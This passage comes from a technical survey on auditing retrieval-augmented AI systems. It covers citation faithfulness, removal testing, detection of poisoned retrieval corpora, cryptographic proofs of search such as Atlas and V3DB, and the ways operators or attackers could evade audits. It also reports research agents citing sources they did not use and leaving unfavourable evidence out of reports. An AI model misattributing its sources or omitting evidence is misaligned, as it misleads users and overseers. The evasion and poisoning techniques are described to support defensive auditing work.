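Other theoretical work also concludes that the auditor needs information the operator does not control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one official audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the required threshold, so the audit certifies only the interface, not the product. For a chatbot, the natural second source is answers that ordinary users have agreed to share. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) requires the auditor to know in advance what honest answers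 would probably look like. The auditor must keep that knowledge secret, or the operator can produce answers to match it.

An auditor cannot rely on clever choice of questions to detect hidden filtering. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) studied a platform that may change its model after the audit, as long as it keeps the same answers to the audited questions. They proved that if the model can fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling. Their proof concerns yes-or-no decisions, but a search system could evade an audit in the same way by keeping a list of audited questions and filtering the evidence for all others.

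Random sampling makes the auditor likely to encounter the filter. If a filter affects 1% of questions, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected question. The auditor still needs an outside reference to recognise the filtering, and has to keep asking new random questions after the official audit ends, from accounts the operator cannot link to the auditor.

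## Tracing an answer to its documents with access to the system

Someone with access to the system can often find out why the registry entry on the stopped CCR8 trial is missing from an answer, which is usually impossible for an outsider.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log | Which passages the search found, dropped and delivered | Whether any of them affected the answer |
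| Log and reruns | Whether the answer changes when the auditor removes or adds a passage | What the model did with the passages internally |
| Log, reruns and the model's internal activity | Which passages the model drew on, often without reruns | Documents that never reached the system |

An operator that rents a model from another company usually cannot see the model's internal activity. Only the model's owner, or someone running an open-weight model, has the access described in the last row.

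### Retrieved, cited and influential

Whether the search retrieved a document, whether the model cited it, and whether it changed the answer are three separate questions. Commercial systems visit many pages they don't cite, and an uncited page can still influence the answer. A model can also write a claim from memory and then cite a passage that happens to match.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. This is stricter than requiring only that the passages support the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) applied a similar standard in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers, and the agents' citations were no more faithful than those of the model they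 started from. An unfaithful citation may still help a reader check the claim, but it misleads an investigator who wants to know where the claim came from.

Some citations lead to the wrong page. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

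Over 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The Decoder reports error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites, and a licensing deal with the publisher did not guarantee a correct citation.

Those tools are now old, and newer chatbots answer news questions well. In February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day about that day's BBC stories. The three best systems got 93.7% to 95.6% right, although performance fell sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise. These scores measure whether the answers were correct, so they do not show that citations have improved as much.

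### Removing a document and running the system again

To find out whether a document influenced an answer, the auditor can remove the document and ask again. In the notation used earlier, the test compares *M*(*q*, *E*) with *M*(*q*, *E* without *d*). The auditor should rerun the question with the full set several times to allow for random variation. If the conclusion changes in three of 20 runs with nothing removed and in four of 20 without the document, the test has found no effect.

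The auditor also has to decide whether to remove the document from the collection or only from the evidence set. In the CCR8 example, the investor newsletter ranked fifth and the registry entry sixth. Deleting the newsletter from the collection would let the registry entry into the evidence set, and that addition might change the answer. Deleting the newsletter only from the evidence set leaves four passages and isolates its effect.

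Removal testing fails when two documents contain the same information. Suppose the drug maker's press release and the news report based on it both state that the trial had 40 patients, and no other passage gives a number.

| Passages in the prompt | Answer to "How many patients were in the trial?" |
|---|---|
| All five | 40 |
| All except the press release | 40 |
| All except the news report | 40 |
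| All except both | The documents don't give a number |

When two retrieved documents contain the same fact, removing one document at a time gives both a score of zero, even if the answer depends entirely on them. This is common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 48 questions about long documents in which a second page repeated the relevant fact. With only five pages retrieved, the results for about half of the questions included both the marked page and a page that repeated the fact.

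Testing pairs of passages would solve the example, but ten passages make 45 pairs, and three or more copies would require testing larger groups. Grouping passages that make the same claim and removing each group together takes fewer tests.

The model may already know the answer from its training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) removed documents to test whether a claim came from them or from the model's memory. Given one claim of each kind, the test ranked them correctly 54% to 67% of the time across six models, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing all the documents at once raised this to 62% to 75%. A large effect from removing a document is therefore good evidence that the document mattered, but a small effect does not show that the model ignored it.

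Removing passages can test only those the model received. To investigate a filter, the auditor should instead add the excluded document at the rank its score would have given it. If the answer then mentions the stopped trial, the exclusion changed what the user learned.

### ProvenAI's four verdicts

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines removal testing with citation checking. Its system gives each retrieved document one of four verdicts.

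| | Removal has a large effect | Removal has a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is a confusing name, since the document exists and the model did receive it. The effect of removal is a weighted sum:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Both changes run from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

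On 7,405 questions that require combining facts from different documents, a small Qwen model answered 53.5% correctly. Its citations scored an average of 71.6% for matching the documents the benchmark lists as necessary, so good citations often accompanied wrong answers. These figures do not cover how much each document influenced the answer, because removing each of ten documents in turn would have required about 11 runs per question.

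The paper reports influence for one example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the right two documents. ProvenAI labelled one of them "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". Of the eight uncited documents, it labelled seven "uncited influential" and one "low influence".

This example is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it seems. ProvenAI sets its threshold at the median score or higher, so about half of the documents normally count as influential. Because the model could cite at most two documents, some uncited ones were almost bound to count as influential. The influence scores also averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the lowest-scoring document must have scored at least 0.70. Removing almost any document changed most of the output, so the scores probably reflected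 changes in wording more than changes in conclusion. An auditor should instead compare the conclusions the model reaches with and without each document.

### Reading influence from the original run

Access to the model's internals can make most of the reruns unnecessary. While a model writes, its attention mechanism gives a weight to every part of the input. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, designed for text, images, audio and video, that adds up the weight each passage receives in the last third of the model's layers. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the passages and images it selected from documents had 95% of the effect of those selected by removal testing. It needed no extra runs, while removal testing needed 16 per question.

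Yan and colleagues also tested whether models cite the sources they use. They replaced the cited sources with blanks of the same length and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. They did the same with an equal number of sources chosen by OmniTrace. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, blanking OmniTrace's choices had 1.7 times the effect of blanking the cited sources with documents, and 3.1 times the effect with audio. Of 120 audio answers that cited a time span, 32 copied the example span from the prompt.

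The gap depends on the model. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited document passages mattered more than OmniTrace's selections, partly because OmniTrace worked badly on that model. Its selections had only a quarter of the effect of those found by removal testing, until the researchers trained it on removal data from the same model. OmniTrace also tends to score longer passages and images higher. An auditor should therefore compare OmniTrace with removal tests on a sample of questions before relying on it.

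### Can the cited text reproduce the answer?

Besides removing a passage to test whether the answer needs it, the auditor can supply only that passage to test whether it is enough to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer, then repeated the question with only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. They describe roughly half of the lists as failing, but the average failure rate across the three models is 36%. All three models are old, and newer ones may list their sources better.

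A method called BLIP searches for a short set of sentences that reproduces the answer and stops when removing any one of them would change the answer. It works with any model, without access to the model's internals, and costs about as much as asking the original question. By comparison, removing sentences one at a time from documents averaging 9,000 tokens (word fragments) took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much.

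BLIP can handle duplicates. In the trial example, the press release alone reproduces "40", so the method finds one copy and can then look for others. But a set of documents that reproduces the answer may leave out most of the evidence. Lin and colleagues point out that the number 3 alone would reproduce the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One unfavourable study might likewise reproduce a "no" that the model had based on ten studies. BLIP therefore suits questions about a name or a date better than questions that require weighing evidence.

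### Finding a planted document afterwards

When an answer looks wrong, the auditor may need to find out whether somebody planted the evidence for it. *Token influence attribution* looks for words that have an unusually strong influence in several retrieved passages. TRACE, a method from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, works in two steps:

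1. For each passage, it calculates how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will write "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps influential phrases that recur in at least four of the five passages.
2. It repeats the calculation with each of these phrases as the target. If the same influential words turn up in at least three passages, it raises an alarm.

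The flagged words included part of the attacker's intended answer in 81% of attacks. The auditor can search the log for passages containing those words and remove those passages as a group to see whether the model's answer changes.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned answers using the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while processing the prompt. The researchers trained a small neural network on activations from correct and poisoned answers. The network compares each new answer with 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of the closest one. This doesn't identify the document responsible for a poisoned answer, so the auditor still has to run removal tests.

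| | TRACE | RevPRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the input) | Activations, and labelled examples of attacks |
| Attacks detected | 88% | 97% to nearly 100% |
| False alarms | 13% | Typically 1–2%, at most 7% in the main tests |
| Time per question | 1 to 9 seconds | About 0.002 seconds |
| Result | Suspicious words | A verdict on the answer |

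The tests of the two methods differed, and both used small models, so the figures are only roughly comparable. TRACE is not designed to catch a single planted document, and it can flag agreement among genuine passages as an attack. Its false alarm rate rose to 39% when at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. RevPRAG detected 97% to 99% of attacks with one planted passage among five, but its training examples did not include true evidence selected to mislead.

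TRACE and RevPRAG work better for investigating a suspicious answer than for monitoring every answer. Suppose attackers target 100 of 100,000 questions. TRACE would catch 88 and raise about 13,000 false alarms, while RevPRAG, with a 1% false alarm rate, would catch 98 and raise about 1,000. But if the auditor already thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being poisoned, an alarm from TRACE raises that probability to 87%.

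*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes RAGCharacter, which traces a wrong answer to a passage and then to the characters in it that best explain the error. An auditor can use it without access to the model's internals, so it works with rented models, but it needs a log of the retrieved passages and their scores.

### Evidence that the agent found and left out

A research agent may retrieve an unfavourable study and leave it out of its report. Reading every log to catch this takes a lot of time, so operators may want to use another model as a judge. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges are reliable. They took records of agents' work, inserted one known fault into a copy of each, and asked judges to score both versions. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

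In one group of 71 pairs, the copy either omitted relevant evidence that the agent had collected or included invented evidence. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of 14 judges, preferred the original in 38% of these pairs, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.7. Equal scores counted as failures, so these rates do not mean that the judges usually preferred the faulty version. The paper does not report separate rates for the 36 omissions and 35 inventions, but earlier tests on medical notes suggest that omissions are harder to catch.

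Judging one step at a time raised GPT-5.4's success rate across all the reasoning faults from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Newer judges may do better, but an operator can also narrow the task without a judge. Software can list every passage that reached the model but that the report doesn't cite, and a person who knows the subject can check the list for anything important.

### What the log must contain

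All of these methods depend on records that the operator made when the system answered. ProvenAI's proposed record covers the retrieved documents, the citations, the verdicts and the way the system measured influence. It doesn't list documents that a filter removed, so it would not help with the missing registry entry. A more useful log would contain the following.

| Entry | What to record | What it lets an auditor find out |
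|---|---|---|
| Query as sent | The user's question, every rewritten query and the time | Whether rewriting steered the search |
| Candidates and scores | Every passage considered, with its score before and after reranking, including those below the cutoff | Whether a document narrowly missed the evidence set or never came up |
| Exclusions with reasons | Each document a filter removed, the rule that removed it and the rule's owner | Whether someone kept the document out deliberately |
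| Passages as delivered | The exact text and order in the prompt, after any shortening | Whether the model received the sentence that mattered |
| Versions | The index, embedding model, reranker, source lists, instructions, language model and its settings | Whether a rerun uses the same system |

For the stopped trial, the registry entry would appear just below the cutoff in the candidate list, or in the exclusion list with the rule that removed it. If it appears in neither list, the search may have missed it, or it may never have entered the index. A log of individual questions does not include documents the operator refused or failed to collect, so the operator needs a separate record of those.

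Some operators cannot complete every row. A search supplier may not disclose its candidates, and Anthropic's search tool encrypts the content of the results it gives developers. Providers also retire old models, which can make an exact rerun impossible, so the log should keep the delivered text and not just its address. Because users' questions can reveal illnesses or legal trouble, the operator should restrict who can read the log and set a date for deleting it.

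An operator who keeps the only copy of the log can edit it before an audit. The operator could delete the line about the blocked registry and renumber the remaining candidates so that the log looks complete. An auditor could detect that edit if the log were tamper-evident or if an outside party received a copy at the time of each answer, but neither safeguard would reveal an exclusion that the operator never recorded.

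## Proving that a search ran as promised over a fixed collection

An operator can edit its own log, so an outsider may want evidence that the operator cannot fake. Cryptography can supply this for the search step. Before answering any questions, the operator publishes a *commitment* to its index, a short value that fixes the index without revealing it. If someone disputes a result, the operator provides a proof that anyone can check against that value.

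Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, state the guarantee precisely. For a published commitment *c*, a query *q* and a result list *R*, the operator proves that it knows an index *G* for which

*R* = Search(*G*, *q*) and *c* = Commit(*G*)

Search is the announced algorithm with its announced settings. The guarantee rules out several manipulations:

- The operator cannot reorder the results or slip a favoured passage into them.
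- It cannot skip candidates or stop the search early if doing so changes the list.
- It cannot answer from an old version of the index while claiming to use the current one.

Proof that a search ran as promised does not ensure that it returned the best passages. Large systems use approximate search, which compares the query with only a small part of the collection and sometimes misses the closest match. Two indexes of the same documents can therefore return different lists, even if neither has been tampered with.

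### Hashes and Merkle trees

A *hash function* turns any text into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding two texts that share a hash would take impractically long. An operator could therefore commit to a collection by publishing a hash of it, but a reader would need every document to check that hash.

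A *Merkle tree* lets the reader check one document at a time. With eight documents, the operator hashes each one to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step to get four hashes, then two, then a single *root*. The operator publishes the root as its commitment.

To prove that document 3 belongs to the collection, the operator sends the document and three hashes. The reader's software uses them as follows:

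1. It hashes document 3 and combines the result with *h*₄, which gives the hash for documents 3 and 4.
2. It combines this with the hash for documents 1 and 2.
3. It combines this with the hash for documents 5 to 8 and compares the result with the published root.

If the operator has changed a word in document 3, the last comparison fails. Doubling the collection adds one hash to the proof, so 100 million documents need 27 hashes (2²⁷ is about 134 million). At 32 bytes each, that is less than a kilobyte.

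### Why belonging to the collection is not enough

Suppose the registry entry on the stopped CCR8 trial ranks third, and the operator replaces it with the sixth-ranked passage. All five returned passages belong to the collection, so all five Merkle proofs pass. The registry entry is still in the tree, so the operator can truthfully claim that the collection includes it. To detect the swap, the reader has to check whether any omitted passage scored higher than a returned one, which depends on passages the reader never received.

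One solution is to let the reader repeat the search. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases*, consider a company that rents its search from a cloud provider. In the simplest version, the provider sends every item the search visited, along with its embedding, its links to other items and the hashes that connect it to the root. The reader's software then reruns the search on these items. If the provider skipped a candidate, the rerun either gives a different result or needs an item that the provider did not send.

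Sending the embeddings themselves took 77.61 MB for one query when each embedding had 3,072 numbers, and the embeddings made up 93% of that data. The researchers' method, VIDA, instead sends a short commitment to each embedding and a proof of the distances. It cut transfer time by up to 99.2% compared with earlier methods.

Neither version suits a dispute with an operator that built the index itself. The reader learns part of the index, which may contain licensed or private material. Zhou and colleagues also assume the data owner is honest and only the cloud provider might cheat.

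### Proving a search without revealing the index

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a short proof that someone did a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the private inputs. To use one, the operator writes the search as a fixed set of equations. The embeddings, distances and all intermediate results are values in these equations, which can all hold only if the search ran as announced. The proof convinces the reader that the operator has values that satisfy the equations, without revealing those values.

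Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, give a small example. Suppose a program outputs either *x*₀ or *x*₁, depending on an earlier result. Two equations can express this:

*b*(*b* − 1) = 0

*y* = (1 − *b*)*x*₀ + *bx*₁

The first equation forces *b* to be 0 or 1, and the second makes the output *y* equal to the corresponding value. An ordinary program calculates only the value it needs, but the equations contain both values, so the operator has to calculate both. A search with many such choices therefore takes a lot of computation to prove.

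Sorting would also be expensive if the equations had to follow every comparison. A cheaper method lets the operator sort the scores outside the proof. The proof then shows that the sorted list *y* contains the same values as the original list *x* by comparing two products:

(*α* − *x*₁)(*α* − *x*₂)… = (*α* − *y*₁)(*α* − *y*₂)…

Here *α* is a random number that the operator cannot choose. Suppose the original scores are 3, 5 and 8, and a dishonest operator replaces the 8 with a 7. If *α* is 10, the products are 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 and 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, so the check fails. Two different lists can give equal products for only a few values of *α*. Since *α* comes from a very large range, a false list has almost no chance of passing.

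### V3DB

V3DB uses a type of search that does the same amount of work for every query. The operator groups the embeddings into clusters, each with a central point. It also compresses each embedding into a short code that refers to entries in a shared codebook. A search has five steps:

1. Measure the distance from the query to the centre of every cluster.
2. Choose the nearest clusters.
3. Build a table of distances between parts of the query and the codebook entries.
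4. Estimate the distance to each passage in the chosen clusters by adding up the table entries for its code.
5. Return the *k* passages with the smallest estimated distances.

For the last step, the proof checks that the sorted list contains the right values and that its first *k* entries are in order. It also checks that no passage below the cutoff is closer to the query than the last one above it, which a Merkle proof alone cannot show. Checking lists this way, instead of writing out every comparison and table lookup, cut the time to make a proof from 527 to 24 seconds in the largest test that Qiu and colleagues could run with both methods.

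Clusters normally differ in size, but a fixed set of equations needs a fixed number of passages. V3DB therefore gives every cluster the same number of slots. It moves embeddings from overfull clusters to nearby ones with room and marks unused slots as empty so they cannot appear in the results. One layout tested on SIFT1M, a standard collection of one million image embeddings, had 1,024 clusters of 2,048 slots each. A search examined eight clusters, or 16,384 slots. Moving 4,461 embeddings to make them fit had almost no effect on search quality.

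The operator publishes a new commitment each time it updates the collection. The commitment combines a Merkle root of the clusters and their contents with a hash of the codebook.

V3DB answers queries without a proof and makes one only when somebody challenges a result. On SIFT1M, a proof took 6.4 seconds with a fast setting and 29.2 seconds with a more accurate one. In separate tests, checking a proof took 6 to 11 milliseconds. Making these proofs requires far more than an ordinary computer. The server had 256 processor cores, and a proof that took 24 seconds used 447 GiB of memory.

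Proofs on request work well with random audits. Even if the operator alters only 1% of results, a few hundred random challenges will probably include an altered one. The auditor needs no outside reference to recognise it, because the operator cannot produce a valid proof for it. But the user needs a signed record, made at the time of the answer, of the query, the results and the commitment. Otherwise the operator could deny having returned that list, or prove a different one.

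### Atlas

Many large systems search a graph instead of clusters, usually with an algorithm called HNSW. Each embedding links to several similar ones. The graph has layers, with few embeddings in the top layer and all of them in the bottom one. The search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current embedding, it drops down a layer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a set of the best candidates and explores their neighbours until the set stops improving.

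This is hard to prove because the search's route and length depend on the query, while the equations must be the same for every query. Avramov and colleagues point out that no short certificate can show that the result is right, so the proof has to cover the entire search. It must also show that every embedding and link along the route matches the commitment. A simple way of checking this would process the whole index for every query.

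Atlas makes the proof feasible partly by having the operator prepare its tables of embeddings and links once, when it builds the index, rather than process the whole index for every proof. The work each proof takes then depends on the length of the search, not the size of the collection.

The researchers also rewrote the search so that it always has the same shape. Atlas joins the upper layers into a single graph, and in the bottom layer it replaces two changing lists with one set of fixed size. Suppose this set can hold only two candidates, currently at distances 5 and 8, and the search finds neighbours at distances 3, 7 and 9. The set will end up holding the candidates at distances 3 and 5 regardless of the order in which the neighbours are added, so Atlas can add all three at once. Avramov and colleagues prove that these changes never alter the result.

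Atlas also fixes the number of steps, which can end a long search early and change its result. When the limit was high enough for 95% of searches, the share of queries that found the true closest match stayed within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary HNSW on collections of whole-number embeddings. On other collections, rounding the embeddings to whole numbers reduced that share by up to a further 5.2 points.

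The third idea is to check all the steps of the search together, because every step needs the same few checks and proving them separately would be slow. Atlas labels each entry with its step number, which prevents the operator from passing off a candidate from one step as a candidate from another.

### Recall and cost

*Recall* here is the share of queries for which the first result is the true closest match. The table compares the two systems on standard collections of image embeddings.

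| Collection | System | Recall | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | V3DB, fast setting | 45% | 6.4 s |
| | V3DB, accurate setting | 50% | 29.2 s |
| | Atlas | Over 90% | 0.8 s |
| 100 million embeddings of 128 numbers | Atlas | Over 90% | 2.0 s |
| 1 million embeddings of 960 numbers | V3DB, fast setting | 15% | 13.4 s |
| | V3DB, accurate setting | 19% | 264 s |
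| | Atlas | Over 90% | 36.7 s |

On the smallest of these collections, an Atlas proof was 16.5 kB and took 40 milliseconds to check. With 100 million embeddings, the proof was the same size and took 70 milliseconds to check. With 960 numbers per embedding, the proof grew to 75.5 kB and took 1.9 seconds to check.

V3DB's low recall matters less if the operator retrieves a longer list. On the 128-number collection, the true closest match was among the first 100 results for 87% to 96% of queries. A reranker could then move it to the top, but V3DB's proof does not cover reranking, so the operator could use that step to favour other passages.

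The 0.8-second figure is also too optimistic for text, because text embeddings are usually longer than 128 numbers. In the complete retrieval-augmented system that Avramov and colleagues built, a proof took 13.3 seconds with the most accurate setting. Compressing the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced the time to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

At a million queries a day, proofs that take 0.8 seconds each would need about nine machines running around the clock, and proofs that take 13.3 seconds would need about 154. Proving a random 1% of the slower queries would need only two machines. An operator could therefore use Atlas for random audits too, even if proving every text search is too expensive.

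*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first proof designed specifically for HNSW. The proof took about 50 seconds for one million embeddings on a single processor thread. In a comparison on similar processors, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5. A zkRAG proof reveals how many steps the search took in each layer, while an Atlas proof reveals nothing about the index beyond the result.

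*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proved a search of a 37 GB dataset in 96 seconds, and the proof took 3 seconds to check. Like V3DB, it uses clusters and compressed codes. Avramov and colleagues report that, on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Atlas had an answer score of 60.3 and a proof time of 2.5 seconds, compared with 46.9 and 6.6 seconds for VeriRAG.

Cluster search may still be competitive for text. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the query with full embeddings, avoiding the errors that compressed codes introduce. VERIF took 11.57 seconds to prove a search of eight million text embeddings of 768 numbers each, and its proofs took 0.62 to 1.48 seconds to check. The Atlas tests did not include VERIF, and the two teams used different collections, so these figures cannot show whether Atlas or VERIF is faster at the same recall.

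### Running the search in a secure enclave

An operator can also run the search in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that even the operating system cannot read or change. Intel, AMD and ARM all have versions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how an outsider can use *remote attestation* to check which software was loaded into an enclave. The processor hashes the software and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider then compares that hash with the published hash of the approved software.

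An enclave runs ordinary software, so it needs no special equations or fixed-size clusters. It could also cover steps that V3DB and Atlas leave out, such as rewriting the query, reranking the results and assembling the prompt. Avramov and colleagues mention Onyx, a system that already runs graph search in an enclave.

In return, users also have to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and the hardware to resist *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. The list of approved software has to be current. A matching hash shows only which program started, so somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it treats sources fairly. If the index is stored outside the enclave, the program must also check each item it loads against a commitment. Otherwise, the operator could change the index without changing the software.

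Qiu and colleagues add that an enclave has to run for every query, including the many that nobody will dispute. A V3DB operator produces a proof only after a challenge, and anyone can check it without trusting a hardware company.

Enclaves are also not yet common in retrieval. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey published in May 2026, found that none of the deployed enclave frameworks it examined protected the databases that store embeddings. It lists attesting individual search results efficiently, without exposing the whole index, as an open design problem.

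### What the proofs leave out

A proof can be valid despite several kinds of manipulation. Qiu and colleagues explicitly exclude the first three in this table, and Avramov and colleagues exclude the last.

| Outside the proof | What a dishonest operator could do | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the query embedding | Turn "CCR8 trial results" into "successful CCR8 trials" and prove a search for that | Publish the rewritten query and the embedding model so that users can repeat the calculation |
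| Refusing to answer or to prove | Ignore challenges to the results it altered | Set a deadline and treat a missing proof as a failed audit |
| Which commitment is current | Publish several commitments and show different ones to different users | Record every commitment in one public log |
| Whether the index is well formed | Include a passage but make it almost impossible to find | Have an auditor inspect or rebuild the index |

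The proofs also do not cover documents the operator excluded before making the commitment, or show that the model received the results. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining Atlas with separate proofs that a language model produced a given answer, which could address the second limitation.

The most troubling omission is that the proofs don't check whether the index is well formed, which lets an operator hide a document while proving that the collection contains it. In a graph, the operator could remove every link to the registry entry, so that the search would never reach it but every proof would still be valid. In V3DB, the operator could put the entry in a distant cluster or mark its slot as empty. Avramov and colleagues note that existing techniques can prove that a graph's links connect similar embeddings, but Atlas does not include such a proof.

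The operator could also store an embedding that does not match the passage's text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, studied this problem in signed packages of documents and embeddings. A signature shows who published a package but not whether the embeddings represent the text, and a commitment has the same limitation.

An auditor with access to the text can recompute the embeddings. But different computers give slightly different numbers, so the auditor may have to accept small discrepancies, and an attacker can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the right passage is at an angle of 30° from the question and another passage is at 33°, where a smaller angle means a closer match. If the auditor accepts differences of up to 4°, the attacker can move the second passage's embedding to 29° and put it first. In general, the attack works when

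angle to the closest other passage − angle to the right passage < tolerance

The auditor must allow a larger tolerance when checking a compressed index, because compression changes the embeddings. On one such index of 57,638 documents, altered embeddings put the attacker's document first for 25% of the targeted questions, and all of the altered embeddings passed the auditor's check. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis blocked all of these attacks by comparing the compressed codes directly. Where rounding made two neighbouring codes plausible, the auditor accepted either one but then replaced it with the auditor's own code, so the attacker could not choose which was used.

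A publisher could run a simpler test without seeing the index, by using the embedding of its own document as the query and asking for a proof of the results. If the operator has proved that the document is in the collection but the search doesn't return it, the index may be badly formed. Approximate search occasionally misses even an exact match, so the publisher should repeat the test with several documents before complaining.

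### What the cryptography depends on

V3DB relies mainly on Poseidon, a hash function designed to require little computation inside zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it than in older standard hash functions.

Atlas makes its commitments using a method called KZG and an elliptic curve called BN254. A large quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which also underlies much of the internet's encryption. Enclaves depend on the manufacturer's digital signatures, which commonly use elliptic curves too. KZG also needs a one-time setup with a secret number, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs.

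In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

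The companies name no algorithm in their statement, so it is not evidence that anyone can forge an Atlas proof or that Atlas is safe. They urge a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which suggests that the weaknesses affect the methods it replaces. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes this transition as one away from elliptic curves and RSA, another widely used method. Atlas depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, so its operators have a reason to plan for a replacement, but which methods are affected is still a guess.

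The statement is mildly reassuring about hash functions. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is a signature method built from ordinary hash functions, so a serious weakness in those functions would probably have affected it. This reasoning applies to standard hash functions but not to Poseidon.

Adopting the NIST standards would not by itself fix Atlas, because they cover encryption and signatures, not proofs about searches. Atlas's designers would have to replace the commitments and the parts of the proof that depend on them. Newer cryptography can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with AI in July, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The attack did not affect any system in production.

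A future break in the cryptography would matter most for proofs made on request. If a user checked and dated a proof before anyone could forge one, it remains good evidence. But if someone challenges a 2026 answer in 2028, the operator makes the proof in 2028, when the cryptography may no longer be secure. Forgery may also have been possible for months before a weakness was announced, if its discoverers kept it secret. Operators should therefore set a short deadline for challenges. They could also publish a second commitment to the same index, using a standard hash function, so that an auditor with access could still identify the original index if the first commitment failed.

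## Showing where documents came from and that none were left out

A search proof covers only the index the operator committed to, so an operator can leave out a document before committing to the index and then prove every later search correct. Suppose a collection holds five documents on CCR8 drugs, and a user asks why a trial ended early. The search returns the three best matches. The scores in this example are invented.

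| Document | Score | Returned from all five | Returned if the operator drops the registry entry before committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry: trial stopped because of side effects | 0.91 | Yes | No |
| Interview with a trial doctor | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| Overview of CCR8 drugs | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Drug maker's press release | 0.66 | No | Yes |
| Investor newsletter | 0.58 | No | No |

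In the last column, the operator has built an index *G*′ of four documents and published its commitment *c*′. It can then prove that

*R*′ = Search(*G*′, *q*) and *c*′ = Commit(*G*′)

Both statements are true, so the proof passes, and the user cannot learn from it that a fifth document existed. Qiu and colleagues mention the wish to suppress unfavourable items about a sponsor as a plausible motive.

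Committing in advance does limit the operator a little. If everyone sees the same commitment, the operator can't hide the registry entry from one user or for one question, because all searches run over the same index.

### What a certificate could cover

| Guarantee | What it proves | Method | Who must cooperate | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The holder of a particular key signed this text | Signed pages, content credentials | Publisher | Standards exist; signed passages are at the research stage |
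| Integrity | The text has not changed since a certain date | Hashes and Merkle trees | Publisher or operator | Mature, but rare in retrieval |
| Correct search | The announced search over a committed index gave these results | Zero-knowledge proof or secure enclave | Operator | Prototypes |
| Coverage | Every document in a stated collection is in the index or on a list of exclusions | Transparency log, receipts, proofs of absence | Publishers, operator, log and watchers | Mature for website certificates, not for retrieval |
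| Delivery | The model received these passages | Signed records, enclave or proof of the model's computation | Operator and whoever runs the model | Parts are in use; the rest is research |
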